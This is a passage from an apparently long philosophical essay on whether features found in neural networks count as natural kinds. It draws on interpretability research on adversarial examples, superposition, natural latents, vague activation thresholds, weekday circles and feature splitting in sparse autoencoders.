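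Bushnaq's critics reply that a language model does thousands of different things, but only a few at once. An autoencoder trained on all of this activity doesn't have room for a thousand animal latents, so it may do better with fifty latents for the underlying variables. This is plausible, but then the result depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose and how often animals appear in the data. The example does show why a good match between a latent and a kind in the world can't establish that the network computes with that kind. But it is imaginary, so it doesn't show that any latent in a real model is like the giraffe.

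### Patterns that people cannot see

People can at least recognise giraffes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers also rely on patterns that people cannot see. They were trying to explain why networks mislabel doctored photographs, such as a panda labelled as a gibbon.

They use the broad definition of a feature, as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, and scale it so that its average is zero. If there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

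average of y × f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after an opponent has altered every image in the most damaging way allowed, such as changing the pixels by less than people would notice. Otherwise it is non-robust. Features in this sense are contents, since they are patterns in images and not parts of a network.

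To test whether non-robust patterns help with classification, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only those patterns could help. They took a photograph, say of a dog, picked a new label, say "cat", and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled the picture a cat. They then added the picture to the new training set as a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

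One version of the experiment assigned the new labels at random, so the visible patterns were almost no help in predicting them. The other used a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a cat and every cat as a ship. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned the visible patterns would then label ordinary dogs as cats.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
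|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The network was right more than four times as often, even when everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by alterations made for the original classifier, as one would expect if different networks pick up the same invisible patterns.

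Eric Wallace objected that information might be leaking from one network to another, because the classifier used to alter the pictures had learned from correct labels. Buckner reports that Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that only the non-robust patterns could have carried the information. That seems right, but it leaves open whether those patterns belong to cats and dogs or to the way networks process pictures of them.

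### Lens flare and birds' feathers

Buckner's comparison with lens flare applies here. Artefacts arise reliably from the way an instrument interacts with what it records, and are neither random noise nor real properties of the data. A flare is good evidence of a bright light and of where it was, but nothing in the scene had the flare's shape or colours, which depend as much on the lens as on the light.

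When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest would set off a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so they were a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day. The aura is a good candidate for a kind of brain event, since it has a typical course of 30 to 45 minutes and a known mechanism in the visual cortex, but nobody would call it a property of the forest. An artefact can therefore be a good kind within the brain or network even though it corresponds to no kind in the world outside.

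But a pattern isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, and they can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Those contrasts may explain why one male's display attracts a mate. If networks are like these birds, some of the patterns they detect could be real kinds that humans can't perceive.

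What counts as an artefact can also depend on one's purpose. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots at the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. A doctor timing a heartbeat may find the overshoot helpful because it marks where the jump is, but someone calibrating a pacemaker could make a serious mistake by reading it as the heart's real voltage. Buckner therefore wants a theory of how artefacts arise in neural networks, so that people know which inferences each sort will support, instead of throwing artefacts away.

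Buckner suggests three ways to start. The first is to classify the patterns. Gabriel Goh had already separated ensembles, in which many individually useless patterns add up to a useful one, from "containments", which mix a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one. Buckner compares containments to grue. The second is to check whether the same pattern appears under very different learning methods, which would make it less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The third is to intervene in the world. In Buckner's example of the auras, no treatment for them would have changed the forest. But suppose a network predicts how proteins fold from a pattern that biologists can't understand. If they could use the pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real.

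Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran something close to the second test. They made one set of images that kept only the patterns used by an ordinary classifier, which were mostly non-robust, and another that kept only those used by a classifier trained to resist alterations. They then trained new networks on each set with four methods. One method learned from labels, and the other three learned without them, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. They scored each set by dividing the accuracy of the networks trained on it by the accuracy that the same method achieved with natural images.

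On CIFAR-10, the robust patterns kept at least 79% of the accuracy under every method, while the non-robust ones fell to 31% under the worst. On a harder set of images, the non-robust patterns kept about 65% when the networks learned from labels but only 7% when they learned by matching copies. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts that suit a particular way of learning. Both sets of patterns came from classifiers that had learned from labels, so their origin alone can't explain the difference.

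This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the invisible patterns being natural kinds on Slater's theory, which requires stability, or on Franklin-Hall's, which requires a category to serve many aims. A method that fills in missing patches is unlikely to pick up faint, scattered differences between pixels, even if they are real. Similarly, a contrast in feathers may be real but matter only to a bird choosing a mate.

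More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) came closer to the theory of origins that Buckner asked for. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they propose that the altered photographs exploit overlaps between features inside the network. If the direction for "gibbon" has a cosine of 0.1 with each of fifty others, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the gibbon signal, but raising all fifty adds 0.5. The alteration looks like noise because the fifty features have nothing in common except their overlap with the gibbon direction. On this view, a network can learn from such pictures because they contain many faint but ordinary features, and gibbons need not have any strange property for it to discover.

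Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that represented 100 artificial features with 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training networks to resist alterations reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in versions trained to resist alterations, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They don't claim that superposition is the only reason networks can be fooled.

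The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that a network trained to resist alterations drops its non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. In artificial data where the researchers had chosen which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. So fragile patterns in the data could be part of what crowds the network, while the crowding makes the network easier to fool. But because the researchers put the fragile patterns into that data, the experiment can't show whether the ones in real photographs belong to the animals.

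### Human concepts and stand-ins for them

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that neural networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but probably don't store the human ones in single units.

His evidence for human concepts includes a method that compares a layer's activations for pictures with and without some property, finds a direction that separates them, and tests whether moving along that direction changes the network's answers. Researchers used it to find that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. A weakness of the method is that if the only orange things in the pictures are basketballs, a direction labelled "basketball" may stand for orange.

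Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that a part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions. He thinks single units do badly on both. In one well-known study, units overlapped by only 30% with the picture regions people had marked for a concept, even in the best examples, and the researchers counted anything above 4% as a match. Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane". Follow-up work found that removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in an extreme case. Removing units would also have small effects if many units did the same job, so this evidence is weaker than the poor overlaps. None of this evidence rules out that directions combining many units represent concepts.

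Human concepts are not necessarily natural kinds. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, which includes "smartphone" and would include "sirloin". He suspects that people lack many more useful concepts than they have, and he leaves open whether ours are mere conventions. So if a network shares a concept with us, that may only show that it learned from our pictures and labels.

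The philosopher Florian Boge is more sceptical. According to Freiesleben, Boge argued in 2023 that networks develop "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. These proxies can replace a concept in some contexts, but they don't capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. An extreme example would be a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow identifies the wolves in the original photographs, but the classifier fails on a photograph of a husky in snow. Boge also thinks that networks may develop proxies for meaningful scientific concepts that nobody has yet. A network could then be the first to track a kind in the world, though its internal state would still be only a proxy for the concept.

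### Natural latents

A more hopeful view is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds learning about the same environment will converge on roughly the same abstractions, because the environment largely determines them. If that were true, human concepts and network features would often match, and the match would be evidence about the world.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a mathematical result that bears on part of this. "Latent" has its older statistical meaning here, an unobserved variable used to explain observations, not an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary. Suppose Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but Alice explains the observations with a hidden variable A and Bob with a different one, B. The result concerns when Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, so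 that anyone who knew B could work out A.

Her variable has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that A accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A)

The other is redundancy, which means that one can work out A from either observation alone:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so you can find it by measuring either one. Once you know it, you can learn practically nothing more about the molecules in one portion from the exact positions and speeds of those in the other.

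The theorem assumes that Bob's variable B mediates too. In that case, Alice has her guarantee if and only if A is a natural latent. Redundancy is enough because A is information that X₁ and X₂ share, and everything they share passes through B, so B must contain A. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, which counts as mediation because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee then requires A to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ as well.

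Real cases are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version and work through an example with a biased coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's chance of landing heads, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because someone who knows it can learn nothing more about one batch from the other. The majority result is very nearly redundant. If the chance of heads is 0.7, both batches will almost certainly have more heads. They are likely to disagree only if the chance is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. In those cases, the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the majority in the first, as much as in a fair coin toss. In all other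 cases it leaves almost none. The average uncertainty should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most twice this much uncertainty about the first majority, or about 0.12 bits. More surprisingly, the same limit applies to *any* variable that mediates between the batches, however oddly a predictor has chosen it.

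The majority itself is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably be just as lopsided, and "more heads than tails" leaves that out. The bias is a better candidate, though no finite batch reveals it exactly. If Carol rounds it coarsely, the two batches will nearly always agree on the value, but some of the connection between them remains unexplained. Finer rounding explains more of the connection but makes the batches disagree more often.

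None of this explains by itself what is wrong with cat+car. If the pair (cat, car) is a natural latent, so is the pair (cat+car, cat−car), because each pair determines the other. The theorem identifies the information that predictors must share, but not the axes along which they divide it. Now suppose X₁ and X₂ are two patches of a picture that both show parts of the same cat. The amount of cat might be a natural latent over these patches, but cat+car can't be, in general, because one can't tell from either patch whether there is a car elsewhere. So one can favour cat over cat+car, provided that everyone has already agreed to divide the picture into patches and not into stranger combinations of pixels.

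That agreement is one of the theorem's assumptions, and real networks may violate others. Two networks seldom make exactly the same predictions, and a classifier that only outputs labels doesn't predict one part of a picture from another. A layer's activations may not account for everything that two observations have in common. Some observations have no natural latent. Where there is one, the theorem guarantees that a network with a suitable hidden variable contains the information, but the vehicles that carry it could still be disorganized, with no neuron or direction carrying it separately.

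It also does not prove the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that many systems will converge on natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that mediate and so suit any predictor with limited capacity. They also point to evidence that separate networks develop similar representations. But today's networks mostly learn from photographs, text and code that people made, at human scale. That could make their representations similar even if the world could be divided in many other ways. A better test would compare networks that had learned about the same things from very different data, such as photographs and measurements of individual molecules.

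## Must a natural kind have a sharp boundary?

The activations of most neurons vary smoothly, as the temperature of a gas does. The responses of the twenty imaginary curve detectors faded steadily as someone rotated the curve, and there was no angle at which they obviously stopped detecting it. If natural kinds need sharp boundaries, this counts against network features being natural kinds, because anyone who says that a neuron detects curves has to choose a cutoff in a continuous range of activations.

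### The sorites paradox

One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains don't make a heap. This old puzzle is called the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the paradox can be set up for any word that clearly applies at one end of a series and clearly fails to apply at the other, if neighbouring cases differ only slightly in whatever determines whether the word applies.

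A curve detector provides such a series. Take 101 pictures of a curve, each rotated slightly more than the last, so that the neuron's activation falls from 10 to 0 in steps of 0.1. Then argue as follows:

1. The neuron fires for picture 1, where its activation is 10.
2. If the neuron fires for one picture in the series, it also fires for the next, where its activation is only 0.1 lower.
3. Therefore, the neuron fires for picture 101, where its activation is 0.

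The conclusion is false, but both premises seem true. One can also run the argument backwards from picture 101 to "prove" that the neuron doesn't fire for picture 1.

Zero is a sharp boundary for a ReLU neuron's activation, but hardly anyone who says "the neuron fires for curves" means that its activation is above zero. Picture 100 has an activation of 0.1, and plenty of pictures with no curve in them may have higher activations. Many language models also use activation functions that are smoother than the ReLU and don't cut off at zero.

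### Three answers

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, reject premise 2. They think that "heap" has a sharp boundary but that we cannot know where it is. On their view, the series also has a last picture for which the neuron fires, perhaps picture 57. Williamson holds that people's use of a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Someone who guessed correctly near the boundary would be right only by luck, and so wouldn't know the answer. The question "does this unit fire for X?" would then always have a yes-or-no answer, though sometimes nobody could find it.

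The view that vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries preserves ordinary logic, but even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe. It is even harder to believe for neurons, because researchers can measure a neuron's activation for every picture to many decimal places. Their ignorance would have to be about where the word "fires" applies, not about the network. If the way researchers use the word fixed that boundary, it would be sharp but would not mark a division in nature.

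Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, think that people have never settled exactly what a vague word means, so there are many acceptable ways to make it precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that any threshold from 3 to 6 is an acceptable reading of "fires". The neuron then fires for pictures with an activation of 6 or more, and doesn't fire for those below 3. For a picture at 4, it is neither true nor false that the neuron fires. On this view, premise 2 is false, because some picture is the last to pass whichever acceptable threshold we choose.

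Awkwardly, "there is a last picture for which the neuron fires" comes out true, although it isn't true of any particular picture that it is the last. The range from 3 to 6 also has sharp edges, and it's unclear why 3 is an acceptable threshold but 2.9 is not. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness.

Degree theorists say that truth itself comes in degrees. In the simplest version, "the neuron fires" is true to degree 0.4 when the activation is 4 out of 10. In a logic that goes back to Jan Łukasiewicz, a sentence "if P, then Q", where P is true to degree p and Q to some lower degree q, is true to degree

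1 − (p − q).

Each step in the series is therefore true to degree 0.99. No single step is noticeably wrong, which explains why premise 2 is so tempting. But a hundred steps that each lose 0.01 reduce the degree of truth from 1 to 0.

This answer suits networks because later layers receive the activation itself, rather than a yes-or-no signal of whether the neuron fired. But it isn't clear why the degree of truth should be the activation divided by 10 rather than, say, the square of that number. A faint curve at the right angle and a bold curve at the wrong angle could also both produce an activation of 4, and it is odd to call them equally good cases of a curve.

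There are clear cases on all three theories, so none of them implies that curve detectors are unreal. I think supervaluationism provides the most useful practical rule, which is to trust a claim about a neuron only if it holds at every threshold researchers could reasonably choose.

### Elements and species

A realist may still want natural kinds to have sharper boundaries than "heap" does. Brian Ellis required natural kinds to be categorically distinct, with no smooth transition from one to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on natural kinds, if two kinds shaded into each other, people would have to draw the line between them, so the kinds would not be natural. The chemical elements meet this requirement because every atom has a whole number of protons, such as 17 for chlorine and 18 for argon.

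Species seem to lack sharp boundaries. Over many thousands of generations one species can turn into another, although no parent along the way belongs to an obviously different species from its own offspring. This is a sorites series with animals instead of pictures. John Locke expected to find "gaps" between real species, saw only smooth gradations, and seems to have concluded that the species people recognise are conventional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hull argued instead in 1965 that because species have vague boundaries, they can't have the essences that essentialists wanted to give them. Ellis could accept Hull's argument and still require sharp boundaries, by denying that species are natural kinds.

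Richard Boyd developed his theory of property clusters partly to answer a similar challenge, which he found in the work of Ian Hacking. If the members of a group merely resemble one another and the group has fuzzy edges, perhaps "people in concert" put them together, rather than nature. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, point out that Hacking doesn't seem to have made this challenge explicitly. Hacking denied implying that such groups are never natural kinds, although he suspected that a great many of them are social kinds.

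Boyd argues that a natural kind can lack a sharp boundary because a causal mechanism groups its members. Interbreeding, for example, helps keep the animals in a species alike. While a population is splitting in two, its halves still interbreed a little, so some animals really are in between. The causal structure itself is fuzzy at the edges, so a definition with a sharp boundary would describe it less accurately. Khalidi agrees that some kinds in nature are fuzzy and that any theory of natural kinds has to allow for them.

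I think Boyd is right about this. Ellis argues that because people have to draw the line, people make the kinds, but that doesn't follow. Nobody can say at what second night begins, yet people didn't invent night. A class can also have a perfectly sharp boundary and be useless, like the class of neurons whose number ends in 7.

But Boyd's answer works only if we can say what belongs to the mechanism. Carl Craver argued that where a mechanism begins and ends depends on what someone is trying to explain. A curve detector has a weight from every neuron in the layer before it, and many of those weights may be tiny. We therefore need another threshold for how large a weight must be before the neuron it comes from counts as part of the curve circuit.

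Still, Boyd's answer suggests a test. If a fuzzy edge belongs to a single kind, the borderline cases should be borderline because the usual mechanism is only partly at work. For example, when the curve is rotated by 20 degrees, some of the earlier line detectors stop responding, which lowers the curve detector's activation. But if the weak activations come from a different set of earlier neurons, they may belong to a second kind.

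### The Titanic neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to text about the Titanic. It also responds weakly to stories about voyages in general, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main job, but he acknowledges that how many jobs a neuron has depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one regards as "one thing".

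Some invented numbers show how much the threshold can matter. Suppose that researchers run a neuron like this one on 100,000 passages of text:

| Subject of the passage | Number of passages | Activation | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 100 | 6 to 10 | 8 |
| Other sea voyages | 400 | 3 to 4 | 3.5 |
| Steam engines | 1,500 | 1 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Anything else | 98,000 | 0 | 0 |

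The same neuron has one job if the researchers count only activations of at least 5, which is half the peak, two jobs if they lower the threshold to 2.5, and three if they lower it to 1.

These invented activations at least have gaps between them. Any threshold above 4 and up to 6 gives the same answer, so "one job" would be fairly safe if no lower threshold were reasonable. A real neuron might also activate at 5 on passages about other shipwrecks and at 2.5 on passages about paddle steamers, which would fill the gaps and leave the researchers with a sorites series again.

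Researchers often set the threshold by percentile instead, looking only at the top 0.1% of passages, for example. Here those are the 100 passages about the Titanic, so the neuron has one job. If the researchers had collected a different 100,000 passages, with only 20 about the Titanic, the top 0.1% would also include 80 passages about other voyages, and the neuron would have two jobs. This seems wrong, because a neuron's job shouldn't depend on how often people write about the Titanic. Setting the threshold at a fraction of the peak avoids this problem, as long as at least one passage in the sample activates the neuron close to its peak. Cammarata is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons, and thinks percentiles are popular because they are easier to think about.

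It would be better to set the boundary by how activations affect the network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in a language model have most of their influence on later parts of the network at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92% of activations each time the model ran increased its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. This is a reason to ignore very weak activations that doesn't depend on convenience.

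But it doesn't settle how many functions the invented neuron has. The top 3% would be 3,000 passages, enough to include all three subjects. And if a neuron's influence grows with its activation, the 97th percentile is no more special than the 96th.

Earlier work also suggests that weak activations matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a tiny part of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. The invented neuron shows how both findings could be true. If the effect of each activation is proportional to its size, a typical Titanic passage has more than five times the effect of a typical steam-engine passage, but there are fifteen times as many passages about steam engines. The total effect is then 800 for the Titanic, 1,400 for other voyages and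 2,250 for steam engines, so the Titanic accounts for only 18% of the sum. A description of what the neuron does when it is most active may therefore not describe what it does most of the time.

The test suggested by Boyd's theory avoids some of this. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Steam engines would count as weak cases of the Titanic neuron's usual job if they activated it through the same circuit as the ship, and as a separate job if they didn't. Cammarata found something similar by looking at the next word in the text. Many of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding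 words. Researchers who count modes must still decide how similar two circuits have to be, but they are at least comparing what the network does and not only how strongly its neurons activate.

### Days of the week in a circle

Variation seems essential to some features, unlike the weak activations discussed so far, which complicate the edge of a category. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. They also found circles for the months.

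A circle is a single feature that needs two dimensions and can't be split into two ordinary ones. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature reducible if one can turn the axes so that the two coordinates are either statistically independent, as they suggest latitude and longitude might be, or never active together. Cat and car come close to the second case, but only on the right axes, because their sum and difference are active together. On a circle, the horizontal position restricts the vertical one however one turns the axes, so neither axis is a sensible feature by itself.

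The models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation.

Perhaps the natural kind is the circle and not any one day. Khalidi makes the same suggestion about physical quantities. All things with mass attract one another, so having mass could be a kind even though having a mass of one kilogram is not. Having a temperature of 0°C is not a kind either. If the circle is like temperature, "Monday" is one of its values and not a kind.

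Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and whether the days have sharp boundaries there depends on whether the points between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that the days mostly fell into seven clusters with nothing in between. But when they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the representation of the early phrase shifted towards Sunday and that of the late one towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

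Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly and came to the opposite conclusion. They reproduced the shifts, but these were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. They also gave Llama 3.1 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but off the circle.

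The gaps do not represent uncertainty about the day either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less definite. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day seemed widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context shifting all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

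On this evidence, Monday and Tuesday are more like chlorine and argon than like two temperatures. The elements also have a meaningful order, but no element lies between chlorine and argon.

### The whole dimension or a region of it?

Some regions of a continuous scale can be kinds. Temperature is continuous, but Khalidi considers solid, liquid and gas excellent candidates for kinds. Warming ice from −20°C to −10°C changes little, whereas warming it from −5°C to 5°C melts it. A region of a scale is a good candidate for a kind if things behave alike throughout it and differently once they cross its edge.

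Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in the circle. They moved an activation around it at constant speed in layer 2 and measured the effect in layer 28. The effect changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so the network's processing sharpens the boundaries. When they moved the activation in layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly. Other researchers had seen similarly smooth changes earlier in 2026, and Gupta and colleagues think the changes were smooth because the interventions were so close to the output. If so, someone who intervenes only in late layers could easily mistake seven kinds for one continuous dimension.

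There are reasons to be cautious about the weekday result. Part of the pattern arises because the model has separate words for the seven days, though a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the output. They also concede that researchers don't yet know how reliably a region where small changes have little effect indicates a genuine state of the network. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate kinds, since there are exactly seven of them.

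Researchers have since reported many other curved representations, which may turn out differently. Gupta and colleagues mention a helix for numbers (2025) and curved surfaces for a model's beliefs (2026). They also cite work from 2026 showing that such shapes can arise from correlations in the training data, and that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate. A neat shape is therefore not enough to make a dimension a natural kind, for much the same reason that a latent needs more than a neat label to be one.

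Colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work, would be a better test because there are shades between red and yellow. Researchers could move an activation from red to yellow in an early layer. If the model's answers passed gradually through every shade of orange, and ordinary descriptions of those shades produced activations along the same path, then the kind would be colour as a whole, and "red" would be one value on its scale. If the answers jumped from red to orange to yellow, the model would have divided a continuous range into kinds of its own, and researchers could check whether its boundaries matched those of English speakers.

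## Is there one right level of detail at which to divide features?

Biologists have long disagreed about how finely to divide living things. Charles Darwin wrote in 1857 that it was good to have both "hair-splitters" and "lumpers". Splitters name new species based on small differences, while lumpers group similar organisms together. In 1918 the zoologist C. Hart Merriam, a splitter, sorted the brown and grizzly bears of North America into about eighty species and subspecies, largely by their skulls. Biologists now classify them all as one species. A lumper can accept all of Merriam's skull measurements and still deny that the differences separate one kind of bear from another.

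Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder faces a similar choice about how finely to divide features, because they must set the number of latents in advance.

### How latents split

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three latents for base64, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 text that encoded ASCII, the standard code for English characters. Researchers call this feature splitting, though strictly the latents split, because the network stays the same and only the dictionary changes.

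Splitting doesn't rule out a right level of detail. Perhaps the small dictionary had too few latents and merged three features that the network represents separately. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find the network's "true features". But a larger dictionary might split the letters into capitals and lowercase letters, and an even larger one might split the capitals. If the splitting continued for as long as researchers added latents, the number of latents for base64 would depend on the size of the dictionary rather than on the network.

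Larger dictionaries also seem to represent things that smaller ones miss. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. So a new latent might be a finer version of an old one, or it might have no counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a way to distinguish these two cases. They wanted to know whether any dictionary provides a canonical set of units, which would have to be unique (it has no rivals), complete (it leaves out nothing necessary) and atomic (none of its members divide into smaller units).

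An autoencoder rebuilds an activation as a sum with one term for each latent, so researchers can take a latent from a large dictionary and add its term to a small dictionary's sum. This method is called stitching. Suppose the activation contains one unit of "cat". If the small dictionary has no cat latent, adding one reduces the error in that direction from 1 to 0. If it already has one, the sum now contains two units of cat, and the error rises from 0 to 1. So if the error falls, the latent added new information, and if it rises, the latent duplicated something already there.

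Testing every combination would have taken far too long, so they compared the direction that each latent adds to the sum with the directions in the smaller dictionary, and found the largest cosine similarity. They called the latent novel if this was below a threshold, and otherwise a reconstruction latent, meaning a version of something the smaller dictionary already had.

One study trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smallest dictionary. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest matches in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When that latent was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all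 657 unmatched latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its overall error by almost 10%. Chance differences between training runs can't explain most of the unmatched latents, because 94% of latents had a close match when the two dictionaries were the same size.

So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern in two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but they had to use a threshold of 0.4 instead of the 0.7 they used for GPT-2. They chose both thresholds by looking at where extra latents stopped helping. There are clear cases on either side, such as "make sure" and a pair of latents with a cosine of 0.99, but the difference between a new feature and a finer version of an old one is a matter of degree.

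Nor did the error level off at some size that might have been the right one:

| Latents in the GPT-2 dictionary | Reconstruction error | Average number of latents active at once |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 35.2 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 42.4 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 43.9 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 42.4 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 43.9 |

If the network had, say, 10,000 equally common features, we would expect the error to fall until the dictionary reached that size and then level off. Instead, it fell more and more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is only weak evidence against a definite number of features, because the curve would also be smooth if some features were much rarer than others, with each of the rarest reducing the error very little.

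### Blue squares

Larger dictionaries have their own problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with an example from Lewis Smith, another interpretability researcher. Suppose that a network represents pictures of circles, squares and triangles, each coloured red, green or blue. Suppose also that each colour and each shape has its own direction of length one, with all six at right angles to one another, so that the activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction.

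A dictionary with six latents can rebuild every picture perfectly by activating two at a time, and a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, can do the same by activating only one. The sparsity penalty is 2 for the separate latents and about 1.41 for the composites, as with the cats and cars that always appeared together. The penalty therefore favours the nine composites, although the network in this example represents only colours and shapes.

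The advantage grows with the number of attributes, such as size or texture, but so does the number of latents required:

| Attributes, with three values each | Separate latents | Penalty per picture | Composite latents | Penalty per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 81 | 2 |

The composites tend to appear as dictionaries grow because a small dictionary has no room for them. They can appear one at a time. If blue squares are especially common, a dictionary with seven latents can keep the original six and use the seventh for blue squares, which saves about 0.59 each time one appears. Bushnaq's giraffe latent involves the same trade.

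The penalty doesn't measure how well the two dictionaries handle new pictures. Suppose the training pictures include every combination except green triangles. The six separate latents can still rebuild a green triangle when one appears. The other eight composites can't, because any mixture of them that includes some green also includes some circle or square, and latents can't take negative values to cancel that shape out. In this example, the separate latents are projectible in a way that the composites are not, which is a reason to prefer them even without a preference for small dictionaries.

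### Taking Einstein apart

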